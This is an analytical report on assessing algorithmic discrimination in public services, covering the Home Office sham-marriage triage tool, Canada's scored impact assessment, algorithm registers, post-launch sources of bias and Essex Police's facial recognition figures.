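Either kind of document can lose information at each stage. The officials who write it work for the organisation that wants the system and may depend on a supplier for the technical facts. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. Officials who write before launch have no results from real use, while those who write afterwards are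 judging a system that colleagues already rely on. A senior official may sign a summary without seeing the figures behind it. If the organisation does not share the document, outsiders cannot check it. If nothing prompts a review, the document goes out of date as the system changes.

### The sham-marriage tool

Most of these losses occurred with a Home Office tool for finding suspected sham marriages. Registrars must refer a couple to the department if either partner is subject to immigration control. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that investigates automated decisions in government, revealed in *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021) that an algorithm has rated each referred couple red or green since at least April 2019. A red rating means that officials should investigate whether the couple are marrying to get round immigration law. The charity's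 *Written evidence (NTL0046)* (2021) to Parliament says that the couple may then face demands for more information, an interview and home visits. Couples who refuse to cooperate cannot marry.

The Home Office's assessment bore the title "Equality Impact Assessment, Demonstrating Compliance with the Public Sector Equality Duty", which rather assumes the answer. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a decision of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals about freedom of information. The assessment included a graph of red ratings by nationality. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor who used to be the charity's research director, read these approximate figures from it:

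| Nationality of at least one partner | Couples rated red | Couples triaged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bulgarian or Greek | 20–25% | fewer than 500 |
| Romanian or Albanian | 20–25% | more than 1,250 for each |
| Pakistani | 15% | more than 1,250 |
| Indian | 10% | more than 1,250 |

The gap between Romanian and Indian couples is too large to be due to chance. With 1,250 couples in each group, a difference between 20% and 10% is about seven standard errors. So officials had detected a disparity using results broken down by group, which is what a critic of vague assessments would ask for.

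They then concluded that the pattern "is not considered, in itself, to be indirect discrimination but a record". They were right that a gap in red ratings is not automatically unlawful. But they said the gap existed because the tool's combination of criteria occurred more often among couples with these nationalities, which is how indirect discrimination tends to arise. The remaining issue was whether the gap was justified, and Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the charity, knew of no justification that the Home Office had offered.

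Officials were more alert to age. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021) reported that the assessment raised possible indirect age discrimination, because the tool's criteria included a couple's age gap and the youngest and oldest people are more likely to be in couples with a wide one. The same reasoning would also have applied to nationality.

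The graph does not show what happened to the couples rated red. If investigators found twice as many sham marriages among Romanian couples as among Indian couples, the department could argue that the tool was following a real difference. openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face 'humiliating' Home Office sham marriage checks* reported that registrars referred 107,432 cases between 2016 and 2022. Officials investigated about 15,000 of them and found 1,319 sham marriages, about 9%. If that rate held for every nationality and officials investigated every red rating, about 182 of every 1,000 triaged couples with a Romanian partner would go through an investigation that found no sham marriage, compared with 91 of every 1,000 with an Indian partner. This is only an illustration, because the totals include years before the 2019 tool. The Home Office was recording both nationalities and the results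 of investigations, so comparing the two looks feasible.

Even that comparison would reflect any unevenness in past investigations, and Binns pointed out that a model trained on the results of those investigations would reproduce the unevenness. The Home Office said the new model would reduce the opportunity for "explicit discrimination" that its earlier rules-based system had created. But it trained the new model on past outcomes, and the charity argued that officials had reached those outcomes under the earlier system.

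### Getting hold of the assessment

The Public Law Project asked for the assessment on 27 November 2020 and received a redacted copy within three weeks. The Home Office withheld most of the tool's eight criteria, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It spent five months on an internal review, and the Information Commissioner sided with it in July 2022. The tribunal dismissed the charity's appeal in 2023. By then three criteria were public: the couple's age difference, the number of journeys they had shared, and whether a registrar had noticed unusual behaviour.

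Readers of the redacted text disagreed about whether nationality was an input. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism understood that the process used nationality data but that nationality alone did not decide the outcome. Binns and Tomlinson both understood that nationality was not one of the criteria.

The charity also wanted the analysis behind the graph. The Home Office replied that it had copied its whole review of nationalities into the assessment and that no further review existed. Tomlinson thought it very likely that a spreadsheet existed. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that preparatory material might well exist, but held that a request for an "equality impact assessment" did not cover the underlying data. The charity's graph was only partly labelled, and nobody could calculate an exact rate from it.

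The tribunal accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination", and suggested that the charity could seek judicial review. The remark about discrimination has been useful to campaigners but carries little legal weight, because the tribunal was settling a dispute about disclosure, its decisions do not bind other courts, and the Home Office was not a party and so did not defend the tool there.

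On 16 February 2023 the charity sent the Home Office a formal letter threatening judicial review. Its grounds, set out in *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* (2023), included indirect discrimination by nationality and a breach of the equality duty. The correspondence showed that the assessment the charity had obtained was out of date. According to the Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, the tool now used six criteria instead of eight, and nobody had told the charity when or why the criteria had changed. Officials had also been reviewing every red rating by hand since at least the end of 2021, although the assessment had seemed to indicate that some couples went straight to investigation. The dispute had produced no judgment under section 149 by April 2026.

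### The equality regulator's guidance and checks

A regulator could in principle do this work for the public, with legal powers that a charity lacks. On 1 September 2022 the EHRC announced in *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022) that it would monitor public bodies' use of AI. On the same day it published its guide to AI in public services, which includes a checklist for English public bodies. The guide is for people who decide whether to introduce AI, people who use or scrutinise it, and contractors who run services for a public body. It covers the equality duty but not data protection or human rights law, so officials who follow it still have other assessments to complete. A question about biased data can easily be left out of every assessment because each team assumes another has dealt with it.

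The EHRC's *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies* extended the advice to cover decisions about commissioning AI as well as using it. Commissioning is the right time to ask a supplier for test data. In slides for a discrimination lawyers' conference, the EHRC also listed a ten-step guide to considering equality in policymaking, six case studies of councils buying and using AI, and joint guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on data protection.

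The results of the monitoring are much harder to find than the guidance. The case studies illustrate how councils can meet the duty, and a regulator picks such examples for their quality, so they cannot show how many councils wrote a poor assessment or none at all. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit argued in 2020 that regulators are themselves subject to the equality duty and should make sure that the organisations they oversee test properly for bias, which requires more than publishing advice.

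### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada gives the people who write assessments much less discretion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about the people a federal department serves. Before such a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reported that agencies responsible for employment, transport, veterans and federal policing had all done so.

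The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the impact and the data. The impact and data questions together are worth 107 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, privacy and ways for people to appeal. The score, as a percentage of the 169 risk points, determines which of four impact levels applies. The table shows the main obligations at each level in the April 2023 version of the directive.

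| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk points | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Public information | No notice | Plain-language notice | Notice and an account of how the system works | Notice and an account of how the system works |
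| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the department reduces the score to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. The head of the department no longer has to approve it, and no human has to make the final decision. The reduction rewards good preparation, but it also lets a department that promises to manage a risk skip some of the checks that would reveal whether it did.

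Canadian officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an uncertain department gets little or no credit. For risk questions, it can make a system look less risky than it is, so the kind of ignorance that lost South Wales Police the *Bridges* case can place a system under lighter rules. If the officials in the example did not know the answers to questions worth 12 of their 95 points, and the lowest options carried no points, the score would fall to 83, or 49%, and the system would again drop to Level II.

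The score also measures how much could go wrong rather than how the system performs, so a Level IV system might treat groups more equally than a Level I system. Departments must answer impact questions about performance for people with different identity factors, including combinations of them. The 2023 directive also requires departments to develop "processes" for testing for bias before launch and monitoring outcomes afterwards. They must publish information on the system's "effectiveness and efficiency" after launch, but the directive does not require them to publish error rates by group. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes amendments in June 2025 that strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions to the assessment.

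On some other points Canada is clearly ahead of England. A Canadian department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It must then review the document on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Going from eight criteria to six, as the Home Office did, would probably count as such a change. A small change to a threshold might not seem to count, although the NEC test showed how much it can alter the errors that different groups face. A department that buys proprietary software must also keep the right to access and test it for an audit or investigation, and to let outsiders do so. If its contract secured those rights, the department could not simply accept a supplier's refusal to allow testing.

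The independence of the expert review depends on who conducts it. The directive allows university researchers and specialists from other public bodies, but also a contractor paid by the department. The department may publish a summary instead of the full review.

### What researchers have counted

Finding out whether other completed assessments contain better evidence than the Home Office's would require reading many of them. Researchers have mostly studied public registers of government AI systems, which are easier to obtain than the assessments.

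Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which organisations describe their algorithmic tools. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies, such as councils and police forces, to use it. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the government reported publishing 26 records from central departments and their agencies, and 10 from devolved and local government, over the previous few months. The tools ranged from a supercomputer that forecasts the weather to a tool that picks out garages for inspection. Some of them pose hardly any risk of discrimination, so the number of records is a poor guide to how visible the riskier tools are to the public.

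*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British register with China's, using official documents and register entries. In China, a company must register an algorithm with regulators before offering it to the public, and failure to register can block the launch. In Britain, the organisation describes its own system, no regulator reviews or approves the entry, and there is no penalty for failing to update it. British entries include what organisations disclose about their impact assessments and their measures against risk. But an entry that only confirms an assessment exists doesn't show whether the organisation tested the system in the field or just wrote a page of reassurance.

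Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted the systems' users, developers and stages of development, then coded the descriptions for information about human discretion, official procedure and the algorithm itself. They found that about 350 of the systems (86%) were for internal use to improve efficiency. The entries contained little about the training staff needed, the judgement they exercised or how they handled uncertainty. The counts are sound, but it takes more interpretation to conclude, as the paper does, that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and not as decisions people could contest. One author did the initial coding, the team settled disagreements by discussion, and they did not measure how consistently different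 coders would have classified the same entry.

Both studies examined how governments describe their systems and did not set out to audit the underlying assessments. There appears to be no published count of how many completed assessments cite measured error rates by group, or of how many organisations updated their assessments after launch. Such a count would be easier to make in Canada, where departments must publish their assessments and a researcher could compare the dates and contents of successive versions. In England, a researcher would first have to send hundreds of freedom of information requests, and the Home Office case suggests that some would take a long time.

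### Early questions, evidence and deterrence

Without those counts, it is difficult to prove or refute the usual defence of assessments, which is that they make officials ask about discrimination early, leave a record that courts can use, and discourage weak projects.

The best-supported benefit of a written assessment is the record it leaves. The Public Law Project drew most of its discrimination case from the Home Office's graph, which persuaded a tribunal that the case probably had some merit. In *Bridges*, the police force's thin 2017 assessment helped show how little the force had investigated. Even a bad assessment can therefore help a claimant who can get it while it still describes the system in use. This depends heavily on publication, and Canada's publication rule suits this purpose much better than England's.

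The Home Office did ask about nationality early on and produced a graph, but it did not justify the disparity between nationalities or, as far as the public record shows, change anything because of it. The Public Law Project told Parliament that its investigations tended to confirm that organisations do not carry out assessments well enough or often enough. The charity looks for problem cases, so they are probably less common than its experience suggests. It recommended routine checks for indirect discrimination for as long as a system is in use.

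A trial can produce figures that officials could not have worked out without one. In 2019 the Ministry of Justice began piloting a digital tool in nine prisons that suggests a security category for each new prisoner. During the pilot, staff using the tool initially placed 10% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic prisoners in Category B, the second-highest level of security, compared with 7% of white British prisoners. The first group was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be placed there. These percentages are not adjusted for offence or sentence, so they cannot show that the tool was at fault, but the ministry had a specific difference to explain before it extended the tool to other prisons.

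Deterrence is the hardest benefit to observe. A project that officials abandon after an honest assessment may never appear in a register, so researchers who study registers can miss the systems that assessments stopped. Canada's two-stage process could provide a partial test, since comparing a department's answers at the design stage and before launch would show whether it had changed the system in between. But the government instructs departments to publish only the second set of answers.

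## Why some discrimination appears only after deployment

An assessment can include good test results for every group and still miss discrimination, because a test before launch covers one version of a system, one set of people and one way of using it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after launch, as data shift, users adapt and people find new uses. Their position paper contains no new measurements, but other researchers have recently measured several of these changes.

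### Different people or conditions

Suppose the welfare department's fraud model wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants with steady working hours and 20% of those with irregular hours, whatever their ethnic group. The supplier tests it on a sample in which 10% of the honest claimants in each ethnic group have irregular hours. The false positive rate is 6.5% for both groups, and the model passes. Among the department's honest claimants, however, 10% of Group A and 40% of Group B have irregular hours. The false positive rate is still 6.5% for Group A but 11% for Group B, about 1.7 times as high.

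Statisticians call it distribution shift when a model is used on people or in conditions that differ from those in its test data, even though the model has not changed. The difference may exist from the first day, if the supplier tested the model on another organisation's customers, or it may build up over years.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked the gradual kind using records of 1.7 million operations on US military veterans. Following the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons use, they trained three models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models by race and sex every three months from 2014 to 2023.

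In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, so a check at launch would not have shown a disadvantage to Black patients. Over the next decade, its accuracy fell for both groups, but it fell further for Black patients, and their false positive rate rose faster. Whether a disparity grew also depended on the measure used. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened, while the model's calibration (how closely its predicted risks matched what happened) became more similar for the two groups.

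The models ran only on past records, so no patient's care depended on them. But they show what a single early test would have missed in a very large population.

### Decisions that shape the next training data

A model trained on past investigations can reproduce their unevenness, as Binns pointed out about the sham-marriage tool. Over several rounds of training, it can also make two identical groups look very different.

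In the invented example below, two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and exactly 10% of claims in each group are wrong. The department can investigate 200 claims a year. In the first year, on a hunch, staff investigate 90 randomly chosen claims from Group A and 110 from Group B. The department then trains a model on the results, treating every uninvestigated claim as correct. Group B now appears riskier, so the department moves 30 investigations from Group A to Group B. It does the same a year later.

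| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigations, A and B | 90 and 110 | 60 and 140 | 30 and 170 |
| Wrong claims found, A and B | 9 and 11 | 6 and 14 | 3 and 17 |
| Recorded rate of wrong claims, A and B | 0.9% and 1.1% | 0.6% and 1.4% | 0.3% and 1.7% |
| Group B's recorded rate relative to Group A's | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Honest claimants investigated, A and B | 81 and 99 | 54 and 126 | 27 and 153 |
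| Precision, A and B | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |

By the third round, Group B looks nearly six times as risky as Group A, and its honest claimants are nearly six times as likely to be investigated. Even under a less extreme rule, which divided investigations in proportion to the wrong claims found, the department would not correct the mistake. The split would stay at 90 to 110 because each year's results would appear to confirm it.

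An analyst could find the error by calculating precision, which divides the wrong claims by the number of investigations instead of the number of claimants. The result would show that the two groups were equally honest. This works here because staff chose at random within each group. A real model picks the most suspicious claims, so precision can differ between groups for other reasons. Investigating a small random sample of all claims every year is a more reliable check.

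Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), classifies feedback loops and describes how the interaction between an algorithm and its surroundings can amplify bias over time. Measuring these loops in a live system is difficult because it requires data on outcomes for people the system passed over.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has data that could start such a loop. Its software recommends candidates to recruiters. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that Jobindex trained the software only on feedback from job seekers whom recruiters had contacted. The software recommended women less often than men, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned this from data collected when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex did not retrain the software during the 27-month study, so its recommendations did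 not feed into a new version.

### Staff who follow or override the output

Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 honest claimants in each of two groups. Staff then dismiss 40 of the flags in Group A as obvious mistakes, but only 20 in Group B. The department therefore investigates 60 honest people in Group A and 80 in Group B, which makes honest claimants in Group B 1.33 times as likely to be investigated. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference. Staff can also make the results of an uneven model fairer by dismissing more of the mistaken flags in the group it flags too often.

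Organisations often offer human review as a safeguard, as South Wales Police did in *Bridges*. Two recent experiments suggest that reviewers are poor at removing a model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people a series of hiring tasks with simulated AI advice. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview from their résumés. The candidates were all men with work histories of similar quality, whose names and club memberships indicated their race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or even-handed advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, whether or not the bias matched a common stereotype.

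*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they picked had done well in an earlier task. Some participants had no AI. Others had either a fair model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a discriminatory one, which favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants without AI tended to favour women, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias over nationality.

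The experiments produced different estimates of how strongly AI advice influences people. In the European study, participants chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were far apart. Some of the difference may arise because Wilson and colleagues matched their candidates for quality, so participants gave up little by following the advice. A department therefore cannot use a figure from an experiment to predict what its own staff will do.

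Records from live recruitment are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could consult the software's recommendations or search the CV database themselves. The table shows women's chance of selection relative to men's.

| Candidates | Relative likelihood, women to men |
|---|---:|
| Software's top picks, with no human choice | 0.70 |
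| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiter's own later search | 0.88 |

Tested alone, the software would have failed the four-fifths rule, but the full sets of candidates whom recruiters contacted passed it. A test before launch can therefore exaggerate a disparity as well as miss one. But recruiters chose when to use the software, and they may have used it for different kinds of jobs than those they handled without it. The ratios also compare everyone in the database, not only people qualified for each vacancy, so many vacancies in male-dominated trades could lower the ratios without any discrimination. Kaya works for Jobindex.

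Evidence about judges is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. These departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The review also cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also found few high-quality studies.

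### Later stages that filter who is affected

Small differences multiply when people must pass through several stages. If women are 0.9 times as likely as men to get through each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule. But their relative likelihood of getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. A later stage can also hide an earlier disparity by offsetting it.

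Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, fills vacancies in seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, runs the search and returns a set of profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

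The process looked fair to women overall, but not when the shortlists for different kinds of jobs were examined separately. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Relative likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
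| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in the worst-paid and part-time jobs, but worse in the others. In property and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over, who form 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, did not appear in the data. Comparing success rates could not have revealed this exclusion, because the excluded group had no success rate.

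The audit does not show which stage caused the disparities. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, TalentClue did not disclose how it ranked people, and the agency kept no record of analysts' keywords or the profiles their searches left out. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts chose the matches. That holds only if analysts ignored the hours candidates wanted. Barcelona Activa would know from the audit that it had a problem, but not whether to retrain its analysts or change its supplier.

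The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, falling from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, but halving both rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points. If there were roughly as many women as men, women went from being about 0.7 times as likely as men to be shortlisted to nearly 0.9 times. This looks like a real improvement, although a change in who applied could have produced it. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous evaluation, which is reasonable, but Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm that could sell such a service.

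Pooling different jobs can similarly hide a disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes 4 million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one supplier's software. The researchers found no adverse impact by race when they combined all the jobs. When they examined each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants had applied for a position where the software recommended Black candidates at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group. Some positions would fall below that threshold by chance, especially those with few Black applicants. But a supplier that reports one average for all its customers gives each employer little information about its own vacancies.

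### Updates from the supplier

An update can make a system better on average but worse for a minority. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 honest claimants belong to Group A and 200 to Group B, and the model wrongly flags 8% of each group. A new version lowers the rate to 5% for Group A and raises it to 10% for Group B. The overall false positive rate falls from 8% to 6%, which the supplier can fairly advertise as an improvement. But honest claimants in Group B, who used to face the same risk of a false flag as those in Group A, now face twice the risk that Group A does.

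Davis and colleagues tested how updates affected their surgical models. Their monitoring software measured performance for all patients together and adjusted a model when its predicted risks drifted from actual results. Over ten years, it adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

The updates brought the readmission model's accuracy gap between men and women back to about its original size. In the pneumonia model, they did not affect that gap or close the one that had opened between Black and white patients. They improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men, who accounted for 91% of operations, so in later years the calibration gap between the sexes was wider than it would have been without updates.

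These were modest statistical corrections, but a supplier's new release may replace the whole model. A deployer can cause a similar change by moving the threshold, as the NEC test showed. Even under Canada's rule on reviewing changed systems, a department can review only the updates it knows about.

### A language model put to uses nobody assessed

A fraud model is built for one task, but a large language model can draft a letter, translate a leaflet or summarise a medical history. A council might assess one for drafting letters, where the main risk may be an unsuitable tone, and later find that social workers are using it to summarise case notes. A summary can leave out something that affects how much care a person receives.

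Suppose a council offers an urgent visit when a model's summary mentions at least three serious conditions. The model omits each condition 5% of the time for men and 15% of the time for women. If a person has exactly three conditions, the chance that the summary mentions them all is 86% for a man (0.95³) and 61% for a woman (0.85³), so the woman is 0.72 times as likely to get the visit.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a London School of Economics study, tested language models on social workers' real case notes about older people's needs in one London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each note with the person's gender changed, then removed any pair whose sentences did not match in length, leaving 617 pairs. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models summarised both versions of each note at six lengths,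 producing 29,616 summaries.

Gemma's summaries of the men's versions contained about 5% more terms for physical health and 8% more for mental health. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men, and it used "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but described the woman as having "health complications". Rickman found very few invented diagnoses, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

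Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. It may have had a small advantage, because it had also tidied and rewritten the notes before summarising them. Rickman points to other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. A good result on one summarising task is therefore weak evidence about another.

No social worker made a decision from these summaries, so their effect on care is inferred. Both newer models date from 2024, and the notes were at most 500 words. Rickman did not examine councils' assessments, so the study does not show how often staff use language models for tasks their councils had not assessed.

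A model can cause different problems in other uses. For *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to write 15,000 simulated patient cases covering 15 heart conditions. For 14 of the conditions, men made up a larger share of the cases than they do in American health data. A medical school that taught with such cases could give students a misleading picture of who gets heart disease, and a test of the model's summaries would not reveal this bias.

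### What a test before launch does find

Rickman's test requires no live decisions. A council could run the published code on old case notes before allowing social workers to use a model, and choose Llama 3 over Gemma. Tests of this kind often find bias. In the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. The true share may be lower, since researchers are more likely to publish a positive result, and many of the models are now old.

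Testing before launch works best for disparities that are built into the model and depend little on how people use it. A buyer can see some problems without any statistics. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Barcelona Activa could have noticed these filters on the search screen and asked the supplier to disable them. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the discriminatory model gave men better grades. A simple test would have found this bias, and the professionals' choices moved in the same direction.

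Some test results also remain valid over time. The Jobindex software recommended too few women throughout the 27 months, and its ratio improved by only about 0.002 a month, so a test at the start would have given the right warning for the whole period. Davis and colleagues found that racial gaps in their readmission model stayed stable for ten years even though its overall accuracy and calibration deteriorated. Repeated checks of that model would have found little new about race, but they would have found the growing accuracy gap between men and women.

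Some discrimination appears only after deployment because earlier tests include too few people to detect it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the size of a group limits how small a disparity a test can reliably detect. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of honest people in one group and 10% in another. A test with 100 honest people in each group has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it needs about 430 in each group. Few organisations could recruit that many Black women over 60 for a trial, but a national benefits system might process claims from that many in a week.

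More realistic testing can expose several of the other causes before they affect many people. A department can test the model on its own recent claims, ask staff to work through those claims with the model's advice, or run a limited pilot, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model. It can also run a supplier's new version alongside the old one before switching. The table shows the earliest point at which an organisation can practically measure each cause, if it has data on the groups concerned.

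| Cause | Earliest point at which it could be measured | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Different people or conditions | Before launch for existing differences, using the deployer's own recent cases; at the next regular check for later changes | Error rates by group, and the share of each group in the conditions where errors are common |
| Selective outcome data | Before training, from records of past investigations; then after each round of decisions | Investigation rates and precision by group, plus results from a random sample |
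| Staff following or overriding the output | In a trial with the staff who will use the system | How often staff accept and reject the output for each group |
| Later stages | Before launch, from records of the existing process; for the new system, once the first cases have passed through every stage | Success rates by group at each stage and overall, separately for different kinds of case |
| Supplier's update | Before the new version goes live, if the supplier gives notice | Results by group from the old and new versions on the same cases |
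| New use of a language model | Before staff begin that use, if managers know about it | Differences between outputs for paired records that differ only in the protected characteristic |

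## From supplier benchmarks to a field test: facial recognition in Essex

By 2023, the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's facial recognition software had shown that a police force could test such software on recruited participants of known sex and ethnicity before using it on the public. Essex Police began regular use of a different product in August 2024, but relied mainly on its supplier's figures until February 2025, when it ran a test of this kind.

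The force buys its system from Digital Barriers, which uses an algorithm made by Corsight, an Israeli company. The force's equality impact assessment has four versions, dated April 2023, August 2024, May 2025 and February 2026. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who also authorises deployments, wrote the last two. The latest, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), is dated 19 February but refers to reports published on 13 March, so someone apparently changed the text without updating the version number.

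### The supplier's figures

The main figures come from a 2022 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It measured how often an algorithm called Corsight_003 wrongly judged that photographs of two different people showed the same person. According to Jennings, NIST set the threshold for a match so that this happened in 1 in 1,000 comparisons for white men, then used the same threshold for everyone else. The last column below shows what those rates would mean if the software compared each passer-by with 2,000 photographs, the average size of an Essex watchlist.

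| Group | False match rate, one comparison | Chance of at least one false match, 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| White men | 0.0010 | 86% |
| Black men | 0.0007 | 75% |
| White women | 0.0005 | 63% |
| Black women | 0.0011 | 89% |

NIST's test was one-to-one, like a passport gate that compares a traveller with a single photograph. Live facial recognition is one-to-many. It compares each passer-by with thousands of photographs on a watchlist, which creates more chances for a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the watchlist has *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, warned that some developers' one-to-many searches work differently, so the last column is only an illustration.

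A police force couldn't use a system that stopped most of the people who walked past, so it has to set a much stricter threshold. A later laboratory test implied about one false match per 100 million comparisons at the Essex setting, roughly 100,000 times fewer than in the benchmark. A test that finds similar error rates at a loose threshold reveals little about the rare, very close resemblances that cause false alerts at a strict one.

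The force also summarised the benchmark in a flattering way. It subtracted the lowest rate from the highest to get a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which looks tiny because all the rates are small. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest shows that Black women were 2.2 times as likely as white women to be falsely matched. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment*, from May 2025, reported that NIST's own ratio for the algorithm was 113, which is higher because NIST compares more groups, including people of different ages and from different regions. At least 21 other algorithms had a lower ratio. Corsight called the article's facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" but would not say which ones.

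In the second American test, by the Department of Homeland Security, the algorithm recognised 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group. But Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out that the test measured bias only in correct matches, not in false ones.

It is also unclear whether NIST tested the software that Essex used. Corsight had last submitted an algorithm to NIST in mid-2022, two years before the force's first regular deployment. The National Physical Laboratory later tested a version called Apollo 4. Jennings does not explain how Corsight_003 relates to Apollo 4, or which version the police vans were running in 2024.

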